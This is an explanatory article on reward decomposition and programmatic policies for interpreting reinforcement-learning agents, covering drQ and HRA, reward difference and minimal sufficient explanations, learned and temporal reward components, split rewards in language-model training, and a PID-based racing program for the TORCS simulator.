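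Laroche and colleagues saw the same problem in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with fruit and two ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Reducing the factor to 0.4 made it play almost optimally, but distant rewards then counted for so little that slight noise in the rewards disrupted its learning.

Van Seijen and colleagues avoided this problem differently. Their best agents in the fruit task and their Ms. Pac-Man agent averaged over all possible next actions instead of using each component's best one, which gives the value of acting at random. The component values then all refer to the same policy and add up correctly, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. Laroche and colleagues add that this method makes agents too cautious near danger, because the values assume that the agent might move into it by accident.

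### When the component values are correct

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's component values become correct when the agent stores them in a table. For every component, state and action, Q_c(s,a) converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy for the total reward. The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning. There must be finitely many states and actions, the agent must update every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each must satisfy

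Σ_t α_t = ∞ and Σ_t α_t² < ∞

The learning rates must therefore shrink so that chance events average out, but slowly enough for the agent to correct any early mistake. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both conditions.

The total is the easier half of the proof. All the components use the same next action, so adding up their updates gives

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) ]

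This is ordinary Q-learning, which was already known to converge. Laroche and colleagues had made a similar argument for a method they called empathic planning, which uses the same next action as drQ.

Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. Proofs for Q-learning rely on a contraction, meaning that the average update shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. Early in training, a single drQ component may have no such contraction because its target depends on which action has the highest total, which can change. In the example, suppose the agent has tried L but not yet R. L looks best, so the gold value of waiting rises towards 9. Once the agent discovers the treasure, R becomes the next action, and 9 is no longer the correct value.

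Juozapaitis and colleagues show that a contraction does exist after a finite number of updates. The total values converge, so their errors eventually become too small to change which action is best. In the example, the best two totals are 12 and 10.8, so errors below 0.6 can't reverse their order. From then on, the policy is fixed and each component only estimates that policy's rewards. With a learning rate of one half, the mistaken 9 would fall to 4.5, then 2.25, and continue towards 0.

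This reasoning works only if each state has a single best action. If the gold were also worth 12, L and R would tie, and the 10.8 for waiting could be all gold or all treasure, depending on how the agent broke the tie. Both answers would correctly describe an optimal policy but give different explanations.

Fatemi and Tavakoli appear to contradict the theorem. They study a broad class of algorithms that also choose the next action by the total, and they write that a component's value doesn't solve a Bellman equation of its own and has no particular meaning until the agent adds it to the others. They are right that it doesn't solve the equation for the best possible policy for that component, since R is a terrible way to get gold. But once drQ has converged, it does solve the equation for the agent's own policy, π*:

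Q_c(s,a) = E[ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,π*(s′)) ]

The gold value is therefore the amount of gold the agent can expect from the actions it will actually take, which is what an explanation needs. The warning still applies during training, while the greedy policy is changing.

### From tables to neural networks

Large problems need a network instead of a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the deep Q-network into drDQN, in which each component has its own network or its own head on a shared one. As in an ordinary deep Q-network, the agent stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random samples from it. It also keeps an older copy of the weights, θ′, to calculate targets, and replaces this copy from time to time. For each component, training reduces the loss

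L(θ_c) = Σ_i ( y_{c,i} − Q_c(s_i,a_i;θ_c) )²

y_{c,i} = r_{c,i} + γ Q_c(s′_i,a⁺_i;θ′_c)

a⁺_i = argmax_{a′} Σ_c Q_c(s′_i,a′;θ′_c)

If s′_i ends the episode, the target y is just the reward r_{c,i}.

Suppose the sampled action in the three-action example is waiting (W), and the older network estimates that R is worth 0.5 in gold and 11 in treasure. If L's estimated total is 10, R has the highest total, so the new targets for W are 0.45 for gold and 9.9 for treasure. Most of the 0.5 error in R's gold estimate is now in W's gold target, so errors in a component can spread from one action to another.

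Other researchers have used the same next action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out the losses of HRA and the 2020 method RD², which differ only in that RD² uses the best action for the total. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) trained agents to play the bluffing card game Coup with separate components for winning, challenging, lying and baiting. They could make an agent more honest after training by leaving the lying component out of the total or counting it as a penalty. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still presents drQ and its deep version as the way to decompose rewards.

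No theorem guarantees that drDQN's component values are correct. Unlike in a table, where each entry changes separately, correcting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Errors in the component values can also leave the agent's actions unchanged, because the agent chooses actions using only the total value. If the gold values were all 50 too high and the treasure values all 50 too low, the agent would choose the same actions.

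### Testing the component values

Juozapaitis and colleagues measured such errors in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for exact calculation. Its reward components are cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), monsters, which also carry a penalty, and treasure (+1 or +15 depending on the chest). Cliffs, monsters and treasure end the episode. The best route leads around the cliffs and past the monster to the larger treasure. They trained agents with deep versions of all three rules and averaged the scores over five runs. At intervals, they used the rules of the grid to calculate the true component values of each agent's current greedy policy and compared these with the values the agent had learned.

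The drDQN and drSARSA agents found the optimal policy, and the average error in their component values fell to nearly zero. The HRA agent failed on both counts. In the cell directly below the treasure, it repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ended. It did this because its component values included an extra expected reward for gold for every action except the one that reached the treasure, as if the agent could collect the gold first. The same error occurs in the smaller three-action example. Versions of the grid with random movement gave similar results.

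drSARSA's good result suggests that its theoretical flaw may have little effect in practice. However, exploration in this experiment fell from 90% to 10%, and errors could be larger with more exploration or more dangerous random moves.

Cliffworld is also a weak test of neural networks. Each component had a linear network with one input per grid cell and no hidden layer. Such a network has a separate weight for every combination of cell and action, so it works like a table. The experiment therefore supports the theory only in the tabular case, which the theory already covers.

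Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained networks with a 64-unit hidden layer on Lunar Lander, where the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. They split the reward into eight components: crashing, landing safely, two kinds of fuel cost, and four smaller rewards for behavior such as staying upright and approaching the landing pad. The drDQN and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently, which shows that both methods can learn a good policy with a network. The HRA agent got steadily worse. They didn't report how close the learned component values were to the true ones.

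MacGlashan and colleagues checked this by comparing the predicted component values with the rewards the agent went on to receive, using a different learning algorithm and a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power. Most predictions matched well, but the one for landing stayed flat at the end of the episode while the real value rose. The simulator gives the landing reward some time after touchdown, and the agent's input didn't include how long it had been waiting. When the researchers added this information and trained a new predictor, the typical error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

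They also found that the predicted value for crashing sometimes rose above 0 once the agent had learned to land, which cannot be right because crashing only ever earns a penalty. The agent still landed well, and forcing the prediction to stay at or below 0 did not change its performance. Good play is therefore poor evidence that the component values are right. Comparing predictions with actual returns gives better evidence, but only for the actions the agent takes, and an explanation also needs values for the actions it did not take.

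### What decomposition costs

Learning several values instead of one can slow the agent down or make it perform worse. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on eight simulated control tasks, mostly walking robots. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network chooses the actions and others estimate their value, with decomposed versions of it. The simplest decomposed version did significantly worse than SAC.

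Part of the trouble came from a safeguard in SAC, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. The simple version took the lower estimate for each component separately. If one network predicts 10 for gold and 2 for treasure, and the other predicts 3 and 8, the totals are 12 and 11, so SAC would use 11. Taking the lower number for each component gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is far too low, the opposite of HRA's error. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by taking all the components from the network with the lower total.

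The components can also interfere with one another when they share a network. In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, episodes rarely ended early, so the agent had few examples of early endings to learn from. The resulting errors in the component values disrupted training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary agent is less affected because some of these errors cancel in the total. For instance, a robot that stops moving loses its reward for progress but also avoids the penalty for effort. A method called CAGrad, which prevents any one component from dominating the shared weights, solved the problem. With both changes, the decomposed agent did slightly better than SAC overall.

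These are the training speeds on an obstacle course for a two-legged robot:

| Version | Training steps per second |
|---|---|
| SAC | 174 |
| Decomposed, with the corrected safeguard | 142 |
| Decomposed, with the corrected safeguard and CAGrad | 26 |

Decomposition alone made training about 18% slower, but the best-performing version was almost seven times slower than SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues think a more efficient calculation could reduce this slowdown.

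Separate values sometimes improve learning, as van Seijen and colleagues had hoped. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on three rewards at once did better on all three when each reward had its own value head than when they shared one. In robotics, *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) builds on HRA with a separate branch of the value network for each component. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also uses one head per component and adjusts the training when two components pull the policy in opposite directions.

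The heads in the last of these systems estimate the value of a state, V_c(s), rather than the value of each action, Q_c(s,a). Their estimates can show, for example, that a robot is predicted to lose reward by falling, but not whether a different action would have reduced the risk. To explain the robot's choices, a designer would also have to train the system to estimate component values for actions.

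## How do separate reward values explain a choice, and where do the components come from?

Component values let a person compare two actions one kind of reward at a time. The simplest display is a set of reward bars, a bar chart of each action's component values. To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of values from the other. The result is a reward difference explanation (RDX), with one entry per component:

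Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive entry is an advantage of a₁, and a negative entry is a disadvantage. The entries add up to the difference between the two Q-values, so the advantages of the preferred action always outweigh its disadvantages. On the barrier track, the RDX for swerving rather than staying in the lane is 0 for finishing and +9 for scraping.

Most choices involve more of a trade-off. In an invented example, a spacecraft is coming in to land, and the agent prefers firing the main engine to leaving it off:

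| Component | Difference in favour of firing |
|---|---|
| Crash | +6 |
| Velocity | +5 |
| Distance | +2 |
| Angle | −4 |
| Fuel | −3 |
| Total | +6 |

Firing makes a crash less likely, slows the descent and keeps the craft closer to the landing pad. It also tilts the craft and burns fuel.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Five differences are easy to read, but a reward with ten or more components produces a long list in which most entries hardly matter. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a positive part, MSX⁺, and a negative part, MSX⁻.

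MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The total disadvantage is

d = Σ_{c: Δ_c<0} |Δ_c|

which is 4 + 3 = 7 in the example. MSX⁺ is then the smallest set M for which

Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

No single advantage is greater than 7, but the sums of two pairs are: crash and velocity (11), and crash and distance (8). When several sets tie for the smallest size, MSX⁺ is the one with the largest sum, which here is {crash, velocity}.

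MSX⁻ shows why the agent's preference needs every reason in MSX⁺. It starts from the just-insufficient advantage, which is the total of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c

Here v is 11 − 5 = 6. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds v. Angle alone is 4, but angle and fuel total 7, so MSX⁻ is {angle, fuel}. If angle were the only disadvantage, the crash advantage of 6 would outweigh it and velocity would be unnecessary.

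A program can find both halves without trying every combination:

1. Add up the disadvantages to get d.
2. Take the advantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds d.
3. Subtract the smallest advantage taken to get v.
4. Take the disadvantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds v.

This greedy procedure works because no other set of the same size can have a larger total. If two components have equal values, the procedure takes them in alphabetical order.

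In the example, the MSX includes every component of the RDX except distance. If the crash difference were +8, crash alone would outweigh the disadvantages, v would be 0, and the MSX would contain only crash and angle. A change of 2 points in one estimate would thus remove velocity and fuel, so errors in the component values can change which reasons a person sees.

If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both halves empty, which means the agent expects the preferred action to be better in every respect. This is a special case, because the formula for MSX⁺ would otherwise select the largest advantage.

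The idea builds on 2009 work by Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black. Their method assumed the worst possible value for any reason an explanation left out, which made explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's actual estimates, because its preference depends on them.

### The same choice with different components

The MSX also depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the spacecraft's designer had combined crash and velocity into one component called "safe descent". Its difference would be +11, enough on its own to outweigh the disadvantages, so MSX⁺ would have one member and v would be 0. MSX⁻ would then need only the larger disadvantage, angle. Fuel would no longer be in the explanation, although the agent and its Q-values would be unchanged.

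| Division of the reward | Differences | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Crash +6, velocity +5, distance +2, angle −4, fuel −3 | Crash, velocity | Angle, fuel |
| Crash and velocity merged | Safe descent +11, distance +2, angle −4, fuel −3 | Safe descent | Angle |
| Velocity and angle merged | Crash +6, motion +1, distance +2, fuel −3 | Crash | Fuel |
| Crash split into hull and legs | Velocity +5, hull +3, legs +3, distance +2, angle −4, fuel −3 | Velocity, hull | Angle, fuel |

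Merging velocity with angle loses more information because the two differences partly cancel, so the largest disadvantage disappears from both the RDX and the MSX. Splitting the crash penalty makes each half smaller than velocity, and the legs drop out only because "hull" comes first alphabetically.

All four explanations are arithmetically correct, and the definitions give no reason to prefer one, so the choice has to depend on what people want to know. A component that combines effects they care about separately can hide a trade-off, especially if those effects often oppose each other.

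### Diagnosing agents in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface for reinforcement learning experts. A user steps through a recorded run, picks two actions and sees their component values along with the RDX and MSX. The researchers used it themselves to examine their Lunar Lander agents and reported three findings.

The first concerned shaping rewards, which a designer adds for intermediate progress because the real goal is too distant to learn from easily. When the researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing near the landing pad, the MSX of the drDQN agent consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for velocity and distance from the pad, although they had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The same was generally true at other points and for the drSARSA agent. The rewards that defined the task had hardly any influence on the choice.

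The agents may still have learned to avoid crashing. A Q-value is the expected return from taking one action and then following the policy, and a good policy can often correct one badly timed engine burn. Both actions may have had almost the same risk of a crash, so the choice between them depended on the shaping rewards.

The RDX also explained why the HRA agent crashed, either by toppling over or by flying out of the frame. Shortly before one crash, the agent preferred doing nothing to firing an engine. The RDX showed that doing nothing avoided expected penalties for fuel, high velocity and instability, which outweighed the penalty for crashing. HRA chooses actions by adding up these expected values, so the RDX correctly showed why the agent made this choice. But it was unreliable as a forecast, because HRA calculates each value for a different policy.

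The researchers also noticed that some of the HRA agent's penalty components had large positive values, which is impossible because the penalties are never above zero. They traced the error to Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each adjustment to the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could push a value slightly above zero. The agent then used that value in the targets for other values, which amplified the error. The researchers could not have spotted this from the total Q-value, since a total can be positive or negative. Designers who know the correct sign of a component can check for such errors without knowing the true values. MacGlashan and colleagues found their impossible crash predictions in the same way.

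### Influence when actions are continuous

An RDX needs two actions to compare, but an agent that sets engine power can choose from infinitely many. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure the influence of each component on the chosen action:

I_c(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s,a) − ∇_a Q_{¬c}(s,a)‖

Q_{¬c} is the total value without component c, ∇_a gives the direction and rate at which a value rises as the action changes, and λ is a step size. The totals with and without c differ only by c's value, so c's influence is how steeply that value changes around the chosen action. A component can have a high value and almost no influence if the agent would collect that value whatever it did. Dividing the influences by their sum gives fractions that a designer can follow over a run or throughout training.

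In ten training runs on Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence, which agrees with the earlier finding. The influence of crashing started high and then fell, the landing reward had little influence at first, and several components never had much effect. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely too heavily on the shaping rewards. The agent still learned to land successfully, so these results are a reason to examine the reward but don't prove that it is faulty.

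The researchers also studied a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, the predicted value of moving forward was close to zero, and the robot often stood still. This suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, the robot made significantly more progress early in training than with a constant weight. This is stronger evidence than the Lunar Lander observations because the researchers tested their diagnosis by changing the supposed cause.

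Component values can't show how an agent would behave after retraining with different weights. In the spacecraft example, removing the fuel penalty would raise the margin in favour of firing from 6 to 9, but only under the present policy. An agent trained without the penalty might approach the pad differently, which would change all the other values too.

### Rewards that are already sums

Components are easiest to get when a programmer has already written the reward as a sum. Lunar Lander's code adds up its terms at each step, so Juozapaitis and colleagues only had to report them separately and divide the shaping term into four. MacGlashan and colleagues did the same for their eight control tasks, without changing the tasks or the total reward. Each term may be a complicated function of the state, as long as the terms are added together.

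*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) applies the same principle to human players. It defines a player's reward as a weighted sum of tactical features:

r = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + …

Here each z is a feature of the play and each θ is its weight. The model estimates how much of each feature will accumulate after an action, and multiplying each estimate by its weight gives the action's component values. The estimates describe how the players in the data behaved, not an optimal policy. They are also less specific for defenders, who all receive the same team-level features at each moment.

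Designers can add component values to a finished agent by training a new network to predict each part of the return under the agent's existing policy. These predictions would describe the results of the agent's behaviour, but the agent would not use them to choose its actions.

However, not every reward has meaningful terms. An Atari game normally gives an agent only the change in score, and a reward function may combine several aims in a single block of code.

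### Splitting reward code with a language model

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the components in a reward's source code. The system answers questions about a trained agent in ordinary language, using five copies of GPT-4.1 with different instructions. One copy selects an explanation tool, one writes code, two check and debug it, and one explains the resulting chart. For a question about expected outcomes, the coding copy receives the reward function and a task description, and must return a new function that gives each component separately, with a short name for each.

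The test agent controlled two pumps that supplied four connected water tanks. Its reward depended on the levels in the two lower tanks:

r = −[100e₁² + 100e₂² + ‖Δu‖²]

The errors e₁ and e₂ are the scaled distances of the tank levels from their targets, and Δu is the change in the pump settings. If e₁ is 0.1, e₂ is 0.3 and one pump setting changes by 0.2, the reward components are −1 for the first tank, −9 for the second and −0.04 for control effort.

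The system then runs the trained policy forward in a simulator from the chosen state and action. It records each reward component at every step, which splits the expected return by reward type and time.

When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve 4,000 seconds into a run, the chart showed that the second tank's error accounted for most of the immediate loss. Both errors then shrank, the second faster than the first. The language model's answer described this as the agent giving priority to the second tank before returning to balanced control.

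The method needs no retraining, but it requires the reward's source code, an accurate simulator and a policy that the simulator can run. If chance affects the outcome, the user would have to average many simulated futures. The result also describes what follows from an action rather than what the agent predicted. If the agent's value estimates were wrong, the simulation could show an outcome that played no part in the agent's choice.

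Kim and colleagues tested whether the system selected the right tool for 90 questions. GPT-4.1 did so 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples. They tested generated code for alternative policies but not for rewritten rewards. The tank reward was also an easy case, with three visible terms. A user can check that the new components add up to the original reward at every step. This would catch a missing term, but not a misleading name or an unhelpful division of the reward.

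### Learning components from the total reward

If the components are not available, an agent can try to learn them from the total reward. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called R-Mask. The designer chooses the number of components, K. A neural network turns each game frame into a map of features, and K smaller networks, the masks, each select part of this map. A further network predicts one reward component from each selection and the agent's action, and training makes the predictions add up to the reward the agent received.

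That requirement alone would allow one component to predict the whole reward while the others stayed at zero. R-Mask therefore has three further training goals:

- Each mask should keep as little information as possible.
- Different masks should share as little information as possible.
- The features should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the score display.

The agent learns component values from the predicted components, choosing the next action the same way drQ does. A person then looks at what each mask highlights and names the component.

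In the Atari game Gopher, the agent protects carrots from a burrowing animal. It earned 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one frame where it did both, R-Mask, which had received only the total rewards, predicted 0.827 and 0.199. In another frame, the agent preferred just moving left over moving left and striking. The RDX was 0.882 − 0.486 = +0.396 for the gopher and 0.683 − 0.730 = −0.047 for the ground, so the gopher accounted for the whole preference. The masks also showed which part of the screen each component depended on, which an RDX does not.

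Lu and colleagues also used a 4-by-4 grid with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2, where they knew the correct components. In one state, the treasure was to the agent's right and the monster to its left:

| Action | Predicted treasure reward | Predicted monster reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
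| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 |

The total for moving right is almost exact, but both of its components are wrong by nearly 0.3. The errors are similar for every action and cancel in the total, so training on the total did not penalize them. Comparing the immediate rewards of two actions also removes most of the error. The predicted treasure advantage of moving right over moving left is 2.001, and the true advantage is 2. The error may not cancel in Q-values, because an action that makes an episode ten steps longer could add almost 3 points of nonexistent treasure before discounting.

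Lu and colleagues' other method, Q-Mask, avoids this problem by using known components and learning only which parts of the state matter to each. In the grid, Q-Mask's masks were much closer to the correct ones than R-Mask's, with average error scores of 0.51 and 1.91 respectively. In the Atari games, however, R-Mask produced clearer masks.

To test the masks, the researchers checked how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked states as from the full state. For R-Mask this was 84.6% in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man. A version without the goals of keeping little information in each mask and sharing little between masks reached 88.2% in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks kept nearly everything visible and looked much alike. Its higher score doesn't make its masks better explanations, because a mask that hides nothing would score 100%.

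Ms. Pac-Man was harder partly because its rewards depend on one another. Ghosts become edible only after the agent eats an energy pill, and the masks for ghosts and pills often looked similar. The method also had trouble predicting the reward for dots, which was 0.25 compared with 5 for a ghost.

Learning the components did not seem to make the agents play badly. In a rough comparison of final scores, R-Mask reached 8,671 in Gopher and 6,962 in Ms. Pac-Man, while agents with known components reached 7,881 and 5,810. But the paper elsewhere describes R-Mask's return in Gopher as slightly lower than with known components, so the scores don't establish an improvement. R-Mask can't explain an already trained agent, because it learns the components, masks and values together.

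### Dividing reward by time

A designer can also divide the return by when the reward arrives. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, call this temporal reward decomposition. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. The discount factor is 0.95:

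| Steps from now | Down | Up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.86 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.26 | −2.45 |
| Total | 3.52 | 3.26 | +0.26 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone prefers flying down only because the coins come sooner. Dividing the rewards by kind would give +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure, which shows what the drone would collect but not why the coins are worth more. Dividing them by time shows the delay but doesn't identify the rewards as coins and treasure. An MSX can't shorten the list of time differences, because all three advantages are needed to outweigh the one disadvantage.

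To learn these values, the network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action. The first N are the discounted rewards expected at each of the next N steps, and the last covers everything later. Suppose the agent receives reward r, and the best action in the next state has the values (v₀, v₁, …, v_N). The training target is

(r, γv₀, γv₁, …, γv_{N−2}, γ(v_{N−1} + v_N))

Each value moves one place later in the target, because a reward three steps from the next state is four steps from the present one. For example, after the drone's first move down, the next state has the values (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0), so the target is (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), which matches the table. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network only on the total, but it did not learn the correct individual values. For long tasks, one output can cover several steps, so six outputs of five steps each cover the next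 30.

The method works with existing agents after some retraining. Towers and colleagues started with deep Q-networks that other researchers had trained on three Atari games. They trained a new network first on the original agent's stored experience and then through play, adding a penalty for choosing different actions from the original.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
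| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% fewer steps per second than training an ordinary deep Q-network. The new Q-values were close to the old ones but not identical, so the explanations strictly apply only to the new agent. As with a distilled program, the difference matters only if the original agent stays in use.

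In Space Invaders, the retrained agent expected a reward about every eight or nine steps, with later rewards spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In Seaquest, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired than if it waited, but the two forecasts then became the same, so the choice affected when the reward would come but not how much the agent expected in the long run.

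Towers and colleagues also made a saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, the ball was most important for the reward one step ahead, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. An ordinary saliency map would combine these effects.

| Source of the components | Requirements | Use with a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward already written as a sum | Access to the separate terms | Requires new component values for the existing policy |
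| TalkToAgent | Reward code, simulator and policy | Yes, without retraining |
| R-Mask | Number of components and knowledge of some irrelevant features | No |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Original agent, stored experience and further play | Yes, after retraining that produces a close copy |

### Split rewards in language models

Several projects from 2026 split the rewards used to train language models. Most do this to improve training and don't produce the component values an RDX needs. A component value is a forecast for one possible action, whereas these methods usually score a response after the model has finished it.

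One common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The result is the response's advantage. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a model to route requests to other language models, calculates this separately for each reward component m:

A^(m) = (r^(m) − μ^(m)) / (σ^(m) + ε)

Here μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method then multiplies each result by a weight and adds them together.

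Suppose two responses score 1 and 0 for accuracy, and 0.2 and 0.4 for brevity. Ignoring ε, the accuracy advantages are +1 and −1, and the brevity advantages are −1 and +1. With equal weights they cancel, so neither response has an overall advantage. Adding the rewards first gives totals of 1.2 and 0.4, so the more accurate response has the advantage. Component advantages, unlike component values, therefore don't generally add up to the advantage calculated from the total reward.

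*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) divides the reward for a long task among its subtasks and calculates an advantage for each. The method then gives most of the credit or blame to the part of the response where a subtask affected the outcome. This could help a developer see which skill a model is learning, but it doesn't predict the result of each possible next step.

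A reward split into components need not be their sum. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, average seven named rewards, including ones for search results, intent and formatting. Training on this average improved a standard measure of search ranking by 3.5 points compared with training on a single reward for the final results. But if the formatting is invalid, the whole reward becomes zero. Component values for the seven rewards would therefore not add up to the value of the total without a further component for this rule.

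Other researchers split the score from a reward model, a network that rates responses during training. The model's last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of internal signals, so dividing those signals into features also divides the score. *IR³* (2026) does this to find features that raise a score without improving the response. A trained network produces the features, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

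*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a reward model by person, into preferences that everyone shares and each user's differences from them. The method recovered individual preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data. On two real datasets, the individual parts did not reliably improve predictions of which response a user would prefer. On one, removing them changed accuracy by only 0.0007, less than the variation between runs.

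## What is a policy written in a domain-specific language, and how is one found?

Reward bars and RDXs show what an agent expects from its actions, while a policy program gives the rule for choosing them. Verma and colleagues tested their method for finding such programs mainly on TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, where one program controls the accelerator and another the steering.

### A small language for policies

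A program in their language takes in a history, which is the sequence of readings from each sensor so far, and outputs the next action. It can combine five kinds of expression:

| Expression | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A fixed number | 0.44 |
| Variable | An input, such as one sensor's history | RPM (engine speed) |
| Operator | A basic operation on numbers or conditions | +, >, if-then-else |
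| peek(x, i) | The reading at position i, where −1 is the latest and −2 the one before | peek([2, 3, 4], −1) = 4 |
| fold(f, x) | The result of applying f to the readings one after another | fold(+, [2, 3, 4]) = 9 |

Verma and colleagues kept the language small so that there are few ways to write the same calculation, which makes the search easier. A fold covers only a fixed number of recent readings (five in the racing experiments), so the same code works early and late in a race.

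Even this language allows an enormous number of programs, and almost none of them would keep a car on the road. The designer therefore limits the search with a sketch, a restricted grammar that fixes the general shape of the programs considered.

The racing sketch uses PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and can, for example, run a car's cruise control. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and calls the difference the error. It then adds up three responses:

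- The proportional response grows with the current error. The further the car is below its target speed, the more gas it gets.
- The integral response grows with the sum of recent errors, so a small shortfall that persists, as on a hill, gets extra gas.
- The derivative response depends on how fast the reading is changing. If the speed is already rising quickly, the controller eases off to avoid overshooting.

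If ε is the target and h the sensor reading, the sketch writes these as

P = ε − h_latest

I = Σ (ε − h) over the last five readings

D = h_previous − h_latest

output = c₁P + c₂I + c₃D

A program can be a single PID controller or a choice between several, in the form "if B then E₁ else E₂". The condition B checks whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above 0, or combines several such checks with "and" or "or". The designer chose this form for driving in advance, so the search only has to find the sensors, constants and conditions.

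### Reading the accelerator program

The search produced this program for Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks:

```
if   0.001 − peek(TrackPos, −1) > 0  and  0.001 + peek(TrackPos, −1) > 0
then 3.97 × peek(0.44 − RPM, −1) + 0.01 × fold(+, 0.44 − RPM)
     + 48.79 × (peek(RPM, −2) − peek(RPM, −1))
else 3.97 × peek(0.40 − RPM, −1) + 0.01 × fold(+, 0.40 − RPM)
     + 48.79 × (peek(RPM, −2) − peek(RPM, −1))
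```

TrackPos is the car's position across the road. It is 0 on the centre line and goes beyond 1 or −1 when the car leaves the track (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2018). The two conditions in the first line are both true only when TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, which is a strip 1 centimetre across on a road 10 metres wide.

The "then" and "else" parts are PID controllers for engine speed, which the program receives on a scale from 0 to 1. They have the same three weights and differ only in the target, which is 0.44 on the centre strip and 0.40 elsewhere.

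Suppose the engine speed has been 0.40 for the last five readings:

| Term | On the centre strip | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159 | 0 |
| Integral | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 | 0 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.161 | 0 |

The TORCS manual *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013) defines an accelerator value of 0 as no gas and 1 as full gas. The car therefore gets about 16% gas on the strip and none elsewhere.

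The code also shows that the two targets are always 0.04 apart, so being on the strip always adds 0.161 to the output. The integral term hardly matters, because with a constant error it is only about 1% as large as the proportional term. The derivative term is much stronger. In the example, if the engine speed rose by more than about 0.003 between two readings, the output would fall below 0 even on the strip, and the car would get no gas.

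The program also doesn't use TORCS's 19 range finders, which measure the distance to the edge of the track up to 200 metres away. The steering program from the same search doesn't use them either. It is a single PID controller that steers towards the centre line using only TrackPos. Without information about the road ahead, the car can't slow down for a bend before reaching it, so it has to keep to a speed that its steering can handle anywhere on the track.

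### Neurally directed program search

Searching for a driving program by making small changes and keeping those that raise the reward often fails, because a small change can alter the reward abruptly. A slightly larger steering constant might make no difference for most of a lap and then send the car into a barrier at one bend. The total reward would collapse, and we couldn't tell from it which moment was at fault.

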